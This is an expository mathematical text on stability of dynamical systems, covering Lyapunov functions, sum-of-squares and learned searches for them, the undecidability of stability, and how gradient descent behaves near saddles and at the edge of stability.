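A Lyapunov function can also help estimate the basin of attraction. If V′ < 0 at every point with V < c except x̄, and these points form a bounded region around x̄, then the whole region belongs to the basin, because a trajectory that starts inside cannot cross its boundary. For example, the energy of a pendulum with friction, v²/2 + 1 − cos θ, changes at the rate −0.2v² and equals 2 at the upright position. This rate is zero at the turning points, where v = 0, but LaSalle's principle covers that case. Every state with |θ| < π and an energy below 2 is therefore in the basin of the hanging position. In particular, a hanging pendulum pushed at a speed below 2 always settles back down without going over the top.

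Another example is the damped oscillator with a spring that weakens as it stretches:

x′ = v, v′ = −x + x³/3 − v.

The system has two other equilibria, at x = ±√3 with v = 0, so the basin of the origin cannot be the whole plane. Fu, Li and You (2026) used it as a test case for *SLyM*, a program that searches for Lyapunov functions. An earlier paper had proved stability using a polynomial with eight terms. SLyM found V = x² + xv + v², and both functions meet the conditions of Lyapunov's theorem within a distance of about 1.48 of the origin.

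The simple function also gives an estimate of the basin. Its rate of change is −V + x³(x + 2v)/3, and since x³(x + 2v) is never larger than V², this is at most −V(1 − V/3). V therefore falls wherever it lies between 0 and 3, so all states with V < 3 are in the basin, including all states within 1.41 of the origin. The ellipse V = 3 passes through the two other equilibria, so any larger level set of V would enclose them and could not lie inside the basin.

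By the direct method, an equilibrium is also globally asymptotically stable if the conditions for asymptotic stability hold in the whole space and V tends to infinity as |x| does. Without this growth in V, a trajectory could go to infinity while V falls towards a positive limit.

Finally, a Lyapunov function can settle cases with zero eigenvalues. For x′ = −x³, V = x² changes at the rate −2x⁴, so 0 is globally asymptotically stable. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, use a similar system in two variables, w′ = −w³ and z′ = −z³ + wᵈ with d ≥ 3. Every entry of its Jacobian at the origin is zero, but V = w² + z² falls at a rate of at least (w⁴ + z⁴)/2 wherever |w| ≤ 1, so the origin is asymptotically stable.

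### Good eigenvalues at every point are not enough

In 1960 Lawrence Markus and Hidehiko Yamabe conjectured that if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a negative real part at every point of the space, and not only at the equilibrium, then the equilibrium attracts every trajectory. This would make eigenvalues a test of global stability. The conjecture is easy to prove with one variable. The proof is hard with two variables, but Feßler, Glutsyuk and Gutiérrez each found one in the 1990s.

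With three or more variables it is false. *Some open problems in low dimensional dynamical systems* (2020) dates the first smooth counterexample, in dimension four, to 1996 and the polynomial ones, in dimension three and above, to 1997. One of them is

x′ = −x + z(x + yz)², y′ = −y − (x + yz)², z′ = −z.

The system x′ = −x + z(x + yz)², y′ = −y − (x + yz)², z′ = −z has a Jacobian whose three eigenvalues all equal −1 at every point. The origin is therefore asymptotically stable, but its basin is not the whole space. The trajectory that starts at (18, −12, 1) is x = 18eᵗ, y = −12e²ᵗ, z = e⁻ᵗ, as substitution confirms, and it goes to infinity.

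In the plane, a system has no closed orbits if the eigenvalues of its Jacobian have negative real parts everywhere. The trace of the Jacobian is the rate at which the flow expands areas, so a negative trace everywhere means that all areas shrink, but the region inside a closed orbit would keep the same area. This argument fails in three dimensions because a closed orbit does not enclose a fixed volume. *Some open problems in low dimensional dynamical systems* listed as open the question of whether a three-variable system that satisfies the hypothesis of the conjecture can have periodic orbits. *A family of Hurwitz polynomial vector fields in ℝ³* (2026) gives polynomial examples that do.

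A related mistake is to compute the eigenvalues of the wrong matrix. Any system with an equilibrium at the origin can be written as x′ = A(x)x, with a matrix A(x) that depends on the state. A 1992 paper claimed that the origin attracts every trajectory if all eigenvalues of A(x) have negative real parts at every x. *Counterexample to a recent result on the stability of nonlinear systems* (Tsiotras, Corless and Rotea, 1996) refuted this with the system x′ = −x + x²y, y′ = −y. Here A(x) can have rows (−1, x²) and (0, −1), so both eigenvalues are −1 everywhere, but the trajectory from (2, 2) reaches infinity after about 0.35 units of time. A(x) is not the Jacobian, whose upper left entry at (2, 2) is 7 rather than −1.

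Any counterexample to the conjecture must have a Jacobian that is not symmetric. Under gradient flow the Jacobian is always symmetric, and if its eigenvalues are negative everywhere, the loss is strictly convex. The squared distance to the minimum is then a Lyapunov function, so every trajectory converges to it. Players who each follow their own gradient have no such guarantee, because the Jacobian of their joint dynamics is generally not symmetric.

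### A Lyapunov function always exists

Failing to find a Lyapunov function does not show that an equilibrium isn't asymptotically stable, since a better candidate might work. Converse theorems show that asymptotically stable equilibria do have Lyapunov functions. According to Kellett's survey *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (2015), Jaroslav Kurzweil and José Luis Massera, in papers they each submitted in the summer of 1955, showed that a smooth Lyapunov function exists if f is continuous and the equilibrium is uniformly globally asymptotically stable. "Uniformly" matters only when f changes with time. Massera also assumed that each starting state has only one trajectory, which allowed a much shorter proof. Local versions cover equilibria that attract only part of the space. For example, *Approximation of Lyapunov Functions from Noisy Data* (2016) describes a smooth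 Lyapunov function on the whole basin of attraction of an exponentially stable equilibrium.

These theorems rarely help in practice because the usual way to construct V requires knowing all the trajectories, which a Lyapunov function is meant to make unnecessary. The construction defines V(x) as the integral of the squared distance to the equilibrium along the future trajectory from x. As the state moves, the part of the integral behind it drops out, so V falls at a rate equal to the current squared distance. For the damped oscillator, this gives V = 1.5x² + xv + v². For x′ = −x³, the integral of x² is infinite because convergence is too slow, but the integral of x⁴ is finite and equals x²/2. Massera's proof includes a general way to choose a suitable integrand.

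For linear systems, the Lyapunov equation provides a way to find a Lyapunov function. For almost all other systems, Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013) note in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* that the converse theorems offer little practical insight into how to find one.

### Searching with sums of squares

The standard automated search for a Lyapunov function V works for polynomial systems. It fixes a degree, writes V as a polynomial of that degree with unknown coefficients, and looks for coefficients that make both V and −V′ positive away from the equilibrium. Even checking whether a given polynomial of degree four is ever negative is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The search therefore uses a stronger condition than necessary, requiring V and −V′ to be sums of squares of other polynomials.

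The sum-of-squares condition is much easier to check. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals zᵀQz, where z is a list of products of the variables and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Because the coefficients of V appear linearly in both V and V′, the search for V is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. For the damped oscillator, V = 1.25x² + (v + x/2)² and −V′ = x² + v² are both sums of squares. The technique is widely used. *Data-driven discovery of polynomial ODEs with provably bounded solutions* (2026) adapts it to fit equations to measured data while finding a Lyapunov function that proves their solutions remain bounded.

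The search can fail even if the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. Ahmadi and Parrilo, with Miroslav Krstic, found a system in two variables with no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree:

x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y.

The function ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that the origin of the system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y is globally asymptotically stable, but no polynomial can. If x starts at 1 and y starts at a large value y₀, x rises to about e^(y₀ − 1)/y₀ before it decays. For y₀ = 10, that peak is about 810. A polynomial V grows only like a power of y₀ at the starting point, but at the peak it must be at least as large as some power of an exponential in y₀. For large enough y₀, V must therefore rise somewhere along the trajectory, so it can't be a Lyapunov function.

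This obstacle concerns only global stability. The linearization at the origin has both eigenvalues equal to −1, so a quadratic Lyapunov function proves local asymptotic stability. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives an asymptotically stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function even in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

Other failures come from the choice of degree. *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi, 2011) shows that for every degree d there is an asymptotically stable cubic system in just two variables that has no polynomial Lyapunov function of degree d or less. Raising the degree does not always help, because one of Ahmadi's systems has a homogeneous Lyapunov function of degree four but none of degree six. Ahmadi and Parrilo give an example that has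 a polynomial Lyapunov function of a given degree but no sum-of-squares one of that degree. They also prove that if a homogeneous system, in which all terms have the same degree, has a polynomial Lyapunov function, then it has a sum-of-squares one of some possibly higher degree.

### No algorithm decides every case

Ahmadi showed in 2011 that deciding whether the origin is asymptotically stable is NP-hard, even for homogeneous cubic systems. Unless P = NP, any method for deciding this must therefore be slow on some inputs, even if it is not restricted to polynomials.

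The proof turns a logic puzzle into a gradient flow. The puzzle is to assign true or false to variables so that exactly one term is true in each of a list of three-term clauses. Ahmadi writes true as 1 and false as 0 and builds a polynomial p as a sum of two kinds of squares. The terms xᵢ²(1 − xᵢ)² vanish only if every variable is 0 or 1. Each clause adds a term such as (x₁ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)², which vanishes only if the clause adds up to 1. So p is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the solutions of the puzzle. Ahmadi then adds a variable to turn p into a polynomial V whose terms all have degree four, and the system is x′ = −∇V.

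If the puzzle has no solution, V is positive away from the origin, so it is a Lyapunov function for its own gradient flow. If the puzzle has a solution, V is also zero at some point other than the origin. That point is a minimum of V, so the gradient vanishes there and at every multiple of the point. Equilibria lie arbitrarily close to the origin, so the origin is not asymptotically stable. Any fast test for asymptotic stability would therefore quickly determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

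In 1976 Vladimir Arnold asked whether any algorithm, however slow, can decide the stability of an equilibrium from the coefficients of a polynomial system, and he later conjectured that none can. Two papers confirmed this in the autumn of 2026. Korda proved it for Lyapunov stability, even for systems with only five variables. Shevchenko and colleagues proved it for both local and global asymptotic stability, for every degree of three or more, provided that the number of variables is large enough. AI systems found both results, and the proof checker Lean has verified the main theorems.

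Both proofs use the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether a given universal computer will eventually stop. Each proof gives a mechanical procedure that converts any input into a polynomial system whose equilibrium is stable if and only if the computer stops on that input. An algorithm that decided stability would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

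Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that if the origin of a homogeneous polynomial system is globally asymptotically stable, the system has a Lyapunov function of a particular rational form. A program that tries these forms one degree at a time will therefore eventually find a proof of stability. If the origin is not globally asymptotically stable, the program runs forever, and there is no computable limit at which it could stop and conclude that no proof exists.

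The homogeneous systems in these proofs have degree three or more, so their Jacobian at the origin is zero and linearisation does not apply. Local asymptotic stability remains easy to decide when no eigenvalue of the Jacobian has real part zero, but global stability can be undecidable even then. Korda's supplement proves this for systems of the form x′ = −x + F(x), whose eigenvalues at the origin are all −1. Testing stability for gradient flow on a homogeneous quartic loss, as in Ahmadi's proof, is NP-hard but decidable, since it reduces to checking whether the loss is positive away from the origin. The smallest number of variables for which undecidability occurs is unknown. For homogeneous systems, both stability questions are decidable with two variables, and their decidability is open with three.

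### Learned search

Finding a Lyapunov function can be very hard, but checking a proposed one is usually much easier. This makes the problem well suited to machine learning, because a wrong guess wastes only the time spent checking it. Several methods train a neural network to serve as V, while others produce a formula. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to translate a system of equations into a formula for a Lyapunov function.

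To train a model to find Lyapunov functions, researchers needed systems with known answers, so they chose a random V and built f to fit it. One part of f points against the gradient of V, with a random strength in each coordinate. The other part is random and at right angles to the gradient, so it does not change V. V is then a Lyapunov function by construction. The model solved 99% of new systems generated in the same way. To test whether it had only learned to invert this procedure, the researchers also gave it systems from a different source that sum-of-squares software had solved, and it found a Lyapunov function for 73% of them. With 300 easier examples added to a training set of one million, it solved 84% of a set of systems with two or three equations. On problems from this set, 25 first-year master's students, who each had 30 minutes for three systems, solved about 9%.

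Success was much lower on random systems that nobody had solved. The model found Lyapunov functions for 11.8% of polynomial systems with two or three equations, while a sum-of-squares program found them for 1.1%. The model also found them for 12.7% of non-polynomial systems, where the sum-of-squares method does not apply. Alfarano and colleagues had removed only the systems with an eigenvalue of positive real part, so an unknown share of the rest were unstable and had no Lyapunov function.

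The 2026 program of Fu and colleagues uses a small language model to propose the terms of a Lyapunov function V, such as x², xv and v², without coefficients. V and V′ are linear in the coefficients, so convex optimisation can fit the coefficients at a sample of points. A separate check then accepts or rejects the result. With five minutes per system, the program succeeded on 326 of 600 generated systems and 92 of 109 examples from the control literature.

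| Method | Generated systems (600) | Systems from the literature (109) |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 326 | 92 |
| SOSTOOLS (sums of squares) | 174 | 68 |
| Transformer of Alfarano and colleagues | 141 | 41 |

SOSTOOLS could attempt only the 400 polynomial systems among the 600. It solved 174 of them, and the new program solved 218. Much of the gain comes from choosing the terms and fitting the coefficients separately. When Fu and colleagues kept only the terms that the 2024 transformer proposed and fitted the coefficients in a separate step, its score on the generated systems rose from 141 to 263. These rates are not comparable with the 10 to 13% in the earlier paper, because Fu and colleagues look for Lyapunov functions on a bounded region rather than on the whole space. Some of their checks are numerical, so not every accepted function is proven to be a Lyapunov function. *A constrained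 symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) also searches over formulas, but treats the Lyapunov conditions as constraints, whereas many learned methods only penalise violations.

In learning dynamics, the structure of the problem often suggests a candidate Lyapunov function. For gradient flow it is the loss, which decreases along the flow. For some learning rules in games it is the relative entropy, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

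## Which critical points of a loss are stable under gradient descent?

The equilibria of gradient descent and of gradient flow, x′ = −∇L(x), are the critical points of the loss L, where its gradient is zero. They include minima, maxima and saddles, but a learner can settle at only some of them.

Gradient flow is the easier case because the loss changes at the rate ∇L · (−∇L) = −|∇L|², which is negative except at equilibria. Gradient flow therefore has no cycles. By LaSalle's principle, a trajectory that stays in a bounded region approaches the set of critical points.

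The Jacobian of gradient flow is minus the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and trajectories do not spiral near an equilibrium. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. By linearisation, a critical point is asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue is positive and unstable if any is negative. Linearisation does not settle the case where the lowest eigenvalue is zero.

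### Lyapunov stable points and local minima

If a loss is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, then the Lyapunov stable points of gradient flow are exactly the local minima. Absil and Kurdyka proved this in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems* (2006). Polynomials are real-analytic, and so is the squared error of a neural network with tanh activations. For losses that are only infinitely differentiable, Absil and Kurdyka showed that a local minimum can be unstable and that a Lyapunov stable point need not be a local minimum.

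A strict local minimum, where the loss is lower than everywhere nearby, is always Lyapunov stable, because the loss itself is then a Lyapunov function. Trouble can arise only where the floor of the valley is level. The first counterexample has two variables:

L(x, y) = e^(−1/y²) · (1 + y² + sin(1/y²)) / (1 + x²), with L = 0 wherever y = 0.

This loss is never negative, so the origin is a local minimum. As y shrinks towards 0, sin(1/y²) oscillates ever faster and creates infinitely many troughs parallel to the x axis. Dividing by 1 + x² makes every trough slope down away from x = 0. At the bottom of a trough y stops changing, so a trajectory that starts at small positive x and y follows its trough instead of reaching the line y = 0, and x grows without limit. Such trajectories start arbitrarily close to the origin, so the origin is unstable. But x grows extremely slowly, taking more than 10⁴²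 units of time to double from a start at y = 0.1.

Conversely, a Lyapunov stable point need not be a local minimum. Absil and Kurdyka's example is L(x) = e^(−1/x²) sin(1/x), with L(0) = 0, which has valleys arbitrarily close to 0 on both sides. A trajectory on a line cannot cross an equilibrium, so one that starts between two valley bottoms stays between them. The point 0 is therefore Lyapunov stable, although the loss is negative at points arbitrarily close to it.

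Real-analytic losses cannot behave in these ways because they satisfy Łojasiewicz's inequality. Near any point z,

|∇L(x)| ≥ c |L(x) − L(z)|^ρ

for some c > 0 and some ρ below 1. Suppose z is a local minimum with L(z) = 0, and follow a trajectory from a nearby state x₀. For each unit of distance travelled, the loss falls by |∇L|, which is at least cL^ρ, so L^(1−ρ) falls by at least c(1 − ρ). Since L^(1−ρ) cannot drop below zero, the whole path has length at most

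L(x₀)^(1−ρ) / (c(1 − ρ)).

Points close to z have a small loss, so paths from them are short and stay near z. For the parabola x²/2, the inequality holds with ρ = ½ and c = √2, and the bound on path length equals |x₀|, the distance to the minimum. In the tilted troughs, the slope along the floor is no larger than the loss. When the loss is tiny, it is much smaller than its ρ-th power, so the inequality fails there and a path can be infinitely long.

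The inequality also gives the converse, that z is unstable if it is not a local minimum. It implies that every critical point close to z has the same loss as z. When z is not a local minimum, some trajectories start arbitrarily close to it with a lower loss. If such a trajectory stayed near z, it would approach critical points with loss L(z), which is impossible because its loss never increases, so it must leave.

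For smooth losses, Absil and Kurdyka show that a point is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a local minimum with no other critical points nearby. For real-analytic losses, strict local minima always meet this condition. Positive curvature is not necessary, since the minimum of x⁴ is asymptotically stable even though the curvature there is zero. All these results still hold when a smooth, symmetric, positive-definite matrix multiplies the gradient, as in some preconditioned versions of gradient flow.

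### Why random starts avoid strict saddles

Instability alone does not show that learners avoid saddles, because an unstable equilibrium can attract every trajectory that starts near it, like the one on the circle r = 1 that each trajectory reaches after a full lap. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, gave the argument that learners avoid strict saddles. They illustrate it with the loss x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, which is the two-valley loss in y plus a bowl in x. Each update multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 + η − ηy². With η = 0.1, a start with |y| below 2 converges to the saddle at the origin only if y is exactly 0. The starts with y = 0 form a line, which has no area, so a random start lies on it with probability zero.

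The general proof has a local and a global part. The local part uses the stable manifold theorem, which shows that any trajectory that stays near a strict saddle forever lies on a surface with one fewer dimension than the whole space for each direction of negative curvature. The surface therefore has zero volume.

A trajectory that converges to the saddle must eventually land on this surface, even if it starts far away. The set of all such starts therefore consists of the surface and every state that reaches it after some number of steps. Let M bound how fast the gradient changes, so that |∇L(x) − ∇L(y)| ≤ M|x − y| for all states x and y. If η is below 1/M, the update cannot send two different states x and y to the same point, because |x − y| would then equal η|∇L(x) − ∇L(y)|, which is smaller than |x − y|. The update therefore has a smooth inverse, and a smooth map cannot turn a set of zero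 volume into one of positive volume. The full set is a countable union of sets with zero volume, so it has zero volume too.

Lee and colleagues call any critical point with negative curvature in some direction a strict saddle, so their theorem also covers most local maxima. Panageas and Piliouras soon relaxed the assumptions in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016), which allows saddles that form a continuum. *Block Coordinate Descent Only Converge to Minimizers* (2017) covers methods that update one block of variables at a time. In *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020) proved that stochastic gradient descent, which uses noisy gradients, avoids strict saddles with probability 1 for every step-size schedule they considered. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search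 method too* (2025) extends saddle avoidance to methods that choose a new step size at every update.

Saddles whose smallest Hessian eigenvalue is zero are harder to treat, because the stable manifold theorem no longer guarantees that the points converging to the saddle lie on a surface of lower dimension than the parameter space. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves avoidance for some of these saddles.

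Avoiding saddles does not guarantee convergence to a minimum. As *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) notes, the saddle-avoidance argument does not show that a bounded trajectory has a limit. For real-analytic losses and small steps, Łojasiewicz's inequality shows this by bounding the length of the path. The saddle-avoidance argument also does not limit the time spent near a saddle. In the example with η = 0.1, gradient descent started with y = 10⁻¹² takes 266 steps to reach y = 0.1.

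### When the minima form a continuum

A neural network with far more parameters than training examples usually has a continuum of minima instead of isolated ones. A two-parameter loss already shows this:

L(x, y) = (xy − 1)²/2.

One example is a model that multiplies its input by x and then by y, and should learn to multiply by 1. The minima of its loss are the points of the hyperbola xy = 1. The loss is a polynomial, so each minimum is Lyapunov stable under gradient flow. None is asymptotically stable, because each has other minima arbitrarily close to it.

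Gradient flow on this loss keeps x² − y² constant, so a state pushed from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) converges to a different minimum, at about (1.054, 0.949). The curvature is zero along the hyperbola of minima, xy = 1, and x² + y² across it. The latter is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although both minima represent the same model. Both are Lyapunov stable under gradient flow, but gradient descent with a fixed step size can be stable at (1, 1) and unstable at (10, 0.1).

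### The threshold 2/η

Near a minimum, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the error along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ at each step. If ηλ is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks and keeps its sign. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the error still shrinks but changes sign at every step, and above 2 it changes sign and grows. A minimum is therefore linearly stable if its sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is below 2/η.

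Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate the threshold with a quadratic loss whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the multiplier in the sharp direction is −0.8 and gradient descent converges. At η = 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2 and gradient descent diverges, although it still converges in the other direction. Standard momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, moves the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for β = 0.9. Nesterov momentum moves it to (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η), or about 1.36/η for the same β.

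For the hyperbola of minima with η = 0.1, the stability threshold 2/η is 20. The minimum at (1, 1) is linearly stable, but the one at (10, 0.1) repels gradient descent from almost every nearby starting point, even though its loss is zero. A larger step size leaves only flatter minima stable.

This seems to conflict with *Reachability of gradient dynamics* (Josz and Ouyang, 2025), which proves that gradient descent with small steps can converge to any local minimum of a definable loss with a Lipschitz gradient. Definable losses are a broad class that includes all functions built from polynomial equations and inequalities, but excludes those with infinitely repeated wiggles like Absil and Kurdyka's examples. The steps must be below 1/M, and their sum must be infinite so that the learner can travel far enough.

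The proof runs gradient descent backwards. It starts with a sequence of states that approach the chosen minimum, each with a slightly higher loss, and traces each one back to a fixed distance from the minimum. The resulting states have a limit point, and stability ensures that gradient descent from that point converges to the chosen minimum.

These results are consistent because M bounds the curvature everywhere. If η is below 1/M, every minimum has sharpness below 1/η, so the threshold excludes none of them. Josz and Ouyang conclude that small steps have no built-in bias against sharp minima. But their theorem guarantees only that gradient descent reaches the chosen minimum from some starting point, not that it is likely to do so from a random one. The theorem also applies to every other critical point that is not a local maximum, including strict saddles, which gradient descent avoids from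 random starting points.

One way to define stability for a discrete learner is to fix the step size. *Lyapunov stability of the Euler method* (Josz, 2025) instead defines a point as stable if, for every ε, there are a δ and a largest allowed step such that every run starting within δ of the point stays within ε of it under any sequence of allowed steps. Josz's criterion combines the loss with a second function that small steps never increase. This function can often be built from a quantity that gradient flow conserves.

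For the loss ½(xy − 1)², whose minima form the hyperbola xy = 1, gradient flow keeps x² − y² constant, but each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies it by 1 − η²(xy − 1)². Until gradient descent reaches a minimum, each step therefore moves the parameters slightly towards x² = y², where the minima are flattest. This drift fades as gradient descent converges. Normalised gradient descent takes steps of fixed length even where the gradient is small, and Josz interprets its behaviour as a built-in preference for flat minima.

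### Exactly at the threshold

When ηλ = 2, the multiplier is −1 and linearisation cannot decide whether the minimum is stable. Higher derivatives decide instead. Take a loss f of one variable with a minimum where ηf″ = 2, and let u be the error. One step turns u into approximately −u, so the useful comparison is between u and the error two steps later. The linear and quadratic parts of the two-step change each contain the factor 2 − ηf″, which is zero, and what remains is

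u → u − (2 / (3(f″)²)) · (3(f‴)² − f″f⁗) · u³,

apart from smaller terms. The minimum is asymptotically stable if 3(f‴)² is greater than f″f⁗, and unstable if it is smaller. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, names the difference 3(f‴)² − f″f⁗ the product-stability of the loss and traces it to earlier work by Chen and Bruna. For a pure quadratic the difference is zero, and the error alternates forever between u and −u.

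The loss x⁴/4 − x²/2 has f″ = 2, f‴ = 6 and f⁗ = 6 at its minimum x = 1, so the threshold is η = 1. The difference 3(f‴)² − f″f⁗ is 96, which is positive, so the minimum is stable at the threshold. Convergence there is slow, and reducing an error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes roughly 600 steps, compared with 11 at η = 0.9. The loss x²/2 + x⁴/4 has a positive fourth derivative and zero third derivative at its minimum x = 0. That minimum is unstable at its threshold, η = 2, because the curvature grows away from the minimum and each step overshoots to a point where the slope is steeper.

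The same difference determines what happens just above the threshold, where the minimum is unstable. If the difference is positive, nearby trajectories settle into an oscillation between two points, which starts small and grows as η moves further past the threshold. The onset of this oscillation is called a flip bifurcation. In the two-valley loss with η = 1.1, gradient descent ends up alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12. Still larger steps can produce longer cycles and chaos.

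With several variables, the exact criterion is due to Mulayoff and Stich (2026), in *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD*. Let v be the unit eigenvector of the sharpest direction, w the gradient of the sharpness, q the fourth derivative of the loss along v, and H the Hessian. In the form that Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, uses, the oscillation is stable if

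3wᵀH⁻¹w − q > 0.

With one variable, this reduces to the earlier condition divided by f″. The term wᵀH⁻¹w is never negative at a minimum, so third derivatives can only help stability. Because this term divides by the curvature in each direction, its largest contributions come from flat directions along which the sharpness changes.

### Neural networks train near the threshold

Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when neural networks are trained with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, their sharpness rises to the threshold and stays there. Until then, the threshold had seemed like a limit to stay below. In one experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With η = 2/600, the sharpness rose through most of training but remained below the threshold of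 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200. The parameters then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as linearisation predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

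In another run, they trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off, then cut η to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only near the new threshold of 300, so the step size had evidently been holding it down. When they followed gradient flow on a VGG network, a common type of image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need η below about 0.0009 to stay under the threshold throughout. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the thresholds given above.

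However, with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness typically falls at the end of training because the loss flattens as the network's predictions become confident. Progressive sharpening is also weaker in wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks.

The threshold was derived for a critical point, but a network at the edge of stability is usually not at one. An identity in Litman's *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) explains why the threshold still applies. If dₖ is the k-th step and H̄ is the average Hessian along it, then the next step is exactly (I − ηH̄)dₖ. Successive steps therefore follow the same rule as errors near a minimum. If the curvature along a step is well above 2/η, the next step reverses direction and is longer. Litman trained a three-layer network with smooth GELU activations on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.5. Both the sharpness and the average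 curvature along the steps levelled off near 2/η = 4.

### What keeps training from diverging

The best-known explanation is the self-stabilisation that Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee proposed in 2023. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, reduce it to two quantities. Let a be the displacement along the sharpest direction and b the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then approximately

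aₖ₊₁ = −(1 + ηbₖ)aₖ, bₖ₊₁ = bₖ + η(α − βaₖ²/2).

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the sharpness varies from place to place. When b is positive, the oscillation a grows. A large oscillation moves the parameters towards flatter regions, because the gradient averaged over its two sides has a component in the direction of rising sharpness. Then b becomes negative, the oscillation shrinks, and progressive sharpening resumes.

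The two forces balance when b = 0 and a² = 2α/β. If we treat the steps as continuous time and let a be the size of the oscillation, the quantity b²/2 + βa²/4 − α ln|a| stays constant. This equilibrium is therefore neutrally stable in this simplified model, and the sharpness keeps rising and falling around 2/η without settling. Real training shows similar swings, though they often shrink over time.

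Gan's bifurcation analysis describes the same mechanism near a continuum of minima. The learner oscillates between the two sides of the continuum, and every two steps also move it along the continuum by about ηa² times the gradient of the sharpness, in the direction that lowers the sharpness. Gan proves that gradient descent with η exactly equal to 2/λ converges to a minimum from all starts close enough, provided that the oscillation criterion is positive and the sharpness is not at a critical point along the continuum. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (2026) also finds movement along the minima and a flip bifurcation across them, but it covers only the last phase of training, after the learner has found the flat minima.

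Replacing x with the product xy in the two-valley loss lets us follow the whole process. The minima with xy = 1 have sharpness 2(x² + y²), and the product xy behaves like a single variable that descends the two-valley loss with an effective step η(x² + y²). If this effective step starts slightly above 1, the threshold for that loss, the product oscillates around 1, and the oscillation slowly lowers x² + y² until the effective step falls just below 1. Gradient descent then converges. By a formula in Gan's *Product-Stability*, the final sharpness is about 2/η − η/2, which is 199.995 for η = 0.01.

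The plain squared loss (xy − 1)² does not show this behaviour. Its product-stability is zero, and gradient descent ends at a minimum with a sharpness well below 2/η, so it is a poor model of the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained. Gan also measured the multivariable version of product-stability in a tanh network trained on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.05 and η = 0.02, and found that it was large and positive while the sharpness oscillated around the thresholds of 40 and 100. It is unknown why networks have this property.

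*Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) offers a rival account, in which training stays bounded because the loss grows more slowly than a parabola around its minimum. The average curvature across an oscillation therefore falls as the oscillation grows, which stops it growing further. This mechanism needs no drift towards flatter regions. In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) analyse it for the loss Sx²/2 − Qx⁴/4, where the oscillation settles at a distance of √((S − 2/η)/Q) from the minimum and the sharpness at the minimum does not change.

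The two accounts overlap because a loss that grows this slowly has a negative fourth derivative, which makes the product-stability positive. They differ in their predictions about the minimum the learner ends at. Self-stabilisation can explain why the sharpness keeps returning to 2/η while the learner makes progress, but bounded oscillation around one sharp minimum cannot.

Litman's explanation uses the whole trajectory instead of the neighbourhood of the threshold. Let dₖ be the k-th step and rₖ an average of the curvature along it. That step changes the loss by exactly −|dₖ|²(2/η − rₖ)/2. Adding these changes over all steps shows that the sum of the gaps 2/η − rₖ, weighted by the squared step lengths, equals twice the total fall in the loss. If the squared step lengths add up to infinity while the loss stays bounded, the average of rₖ with the same weights must approach 2/η.

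The argument depends heavily on that condition. On the loss x²/2 with η = 0.5, each step is half as long as the previous one, so the squared lengths have a finite sum, and the average curvature is 1 rather than 2/η = 4. The argument shows that a learner that keeps moving must encounter curvature near 2/η, but it doesn't explain why a neural network would keep moving. Litman acknowledges that it also doesn't predict how long the learner stays near the threshold or how fast the loss falls there.

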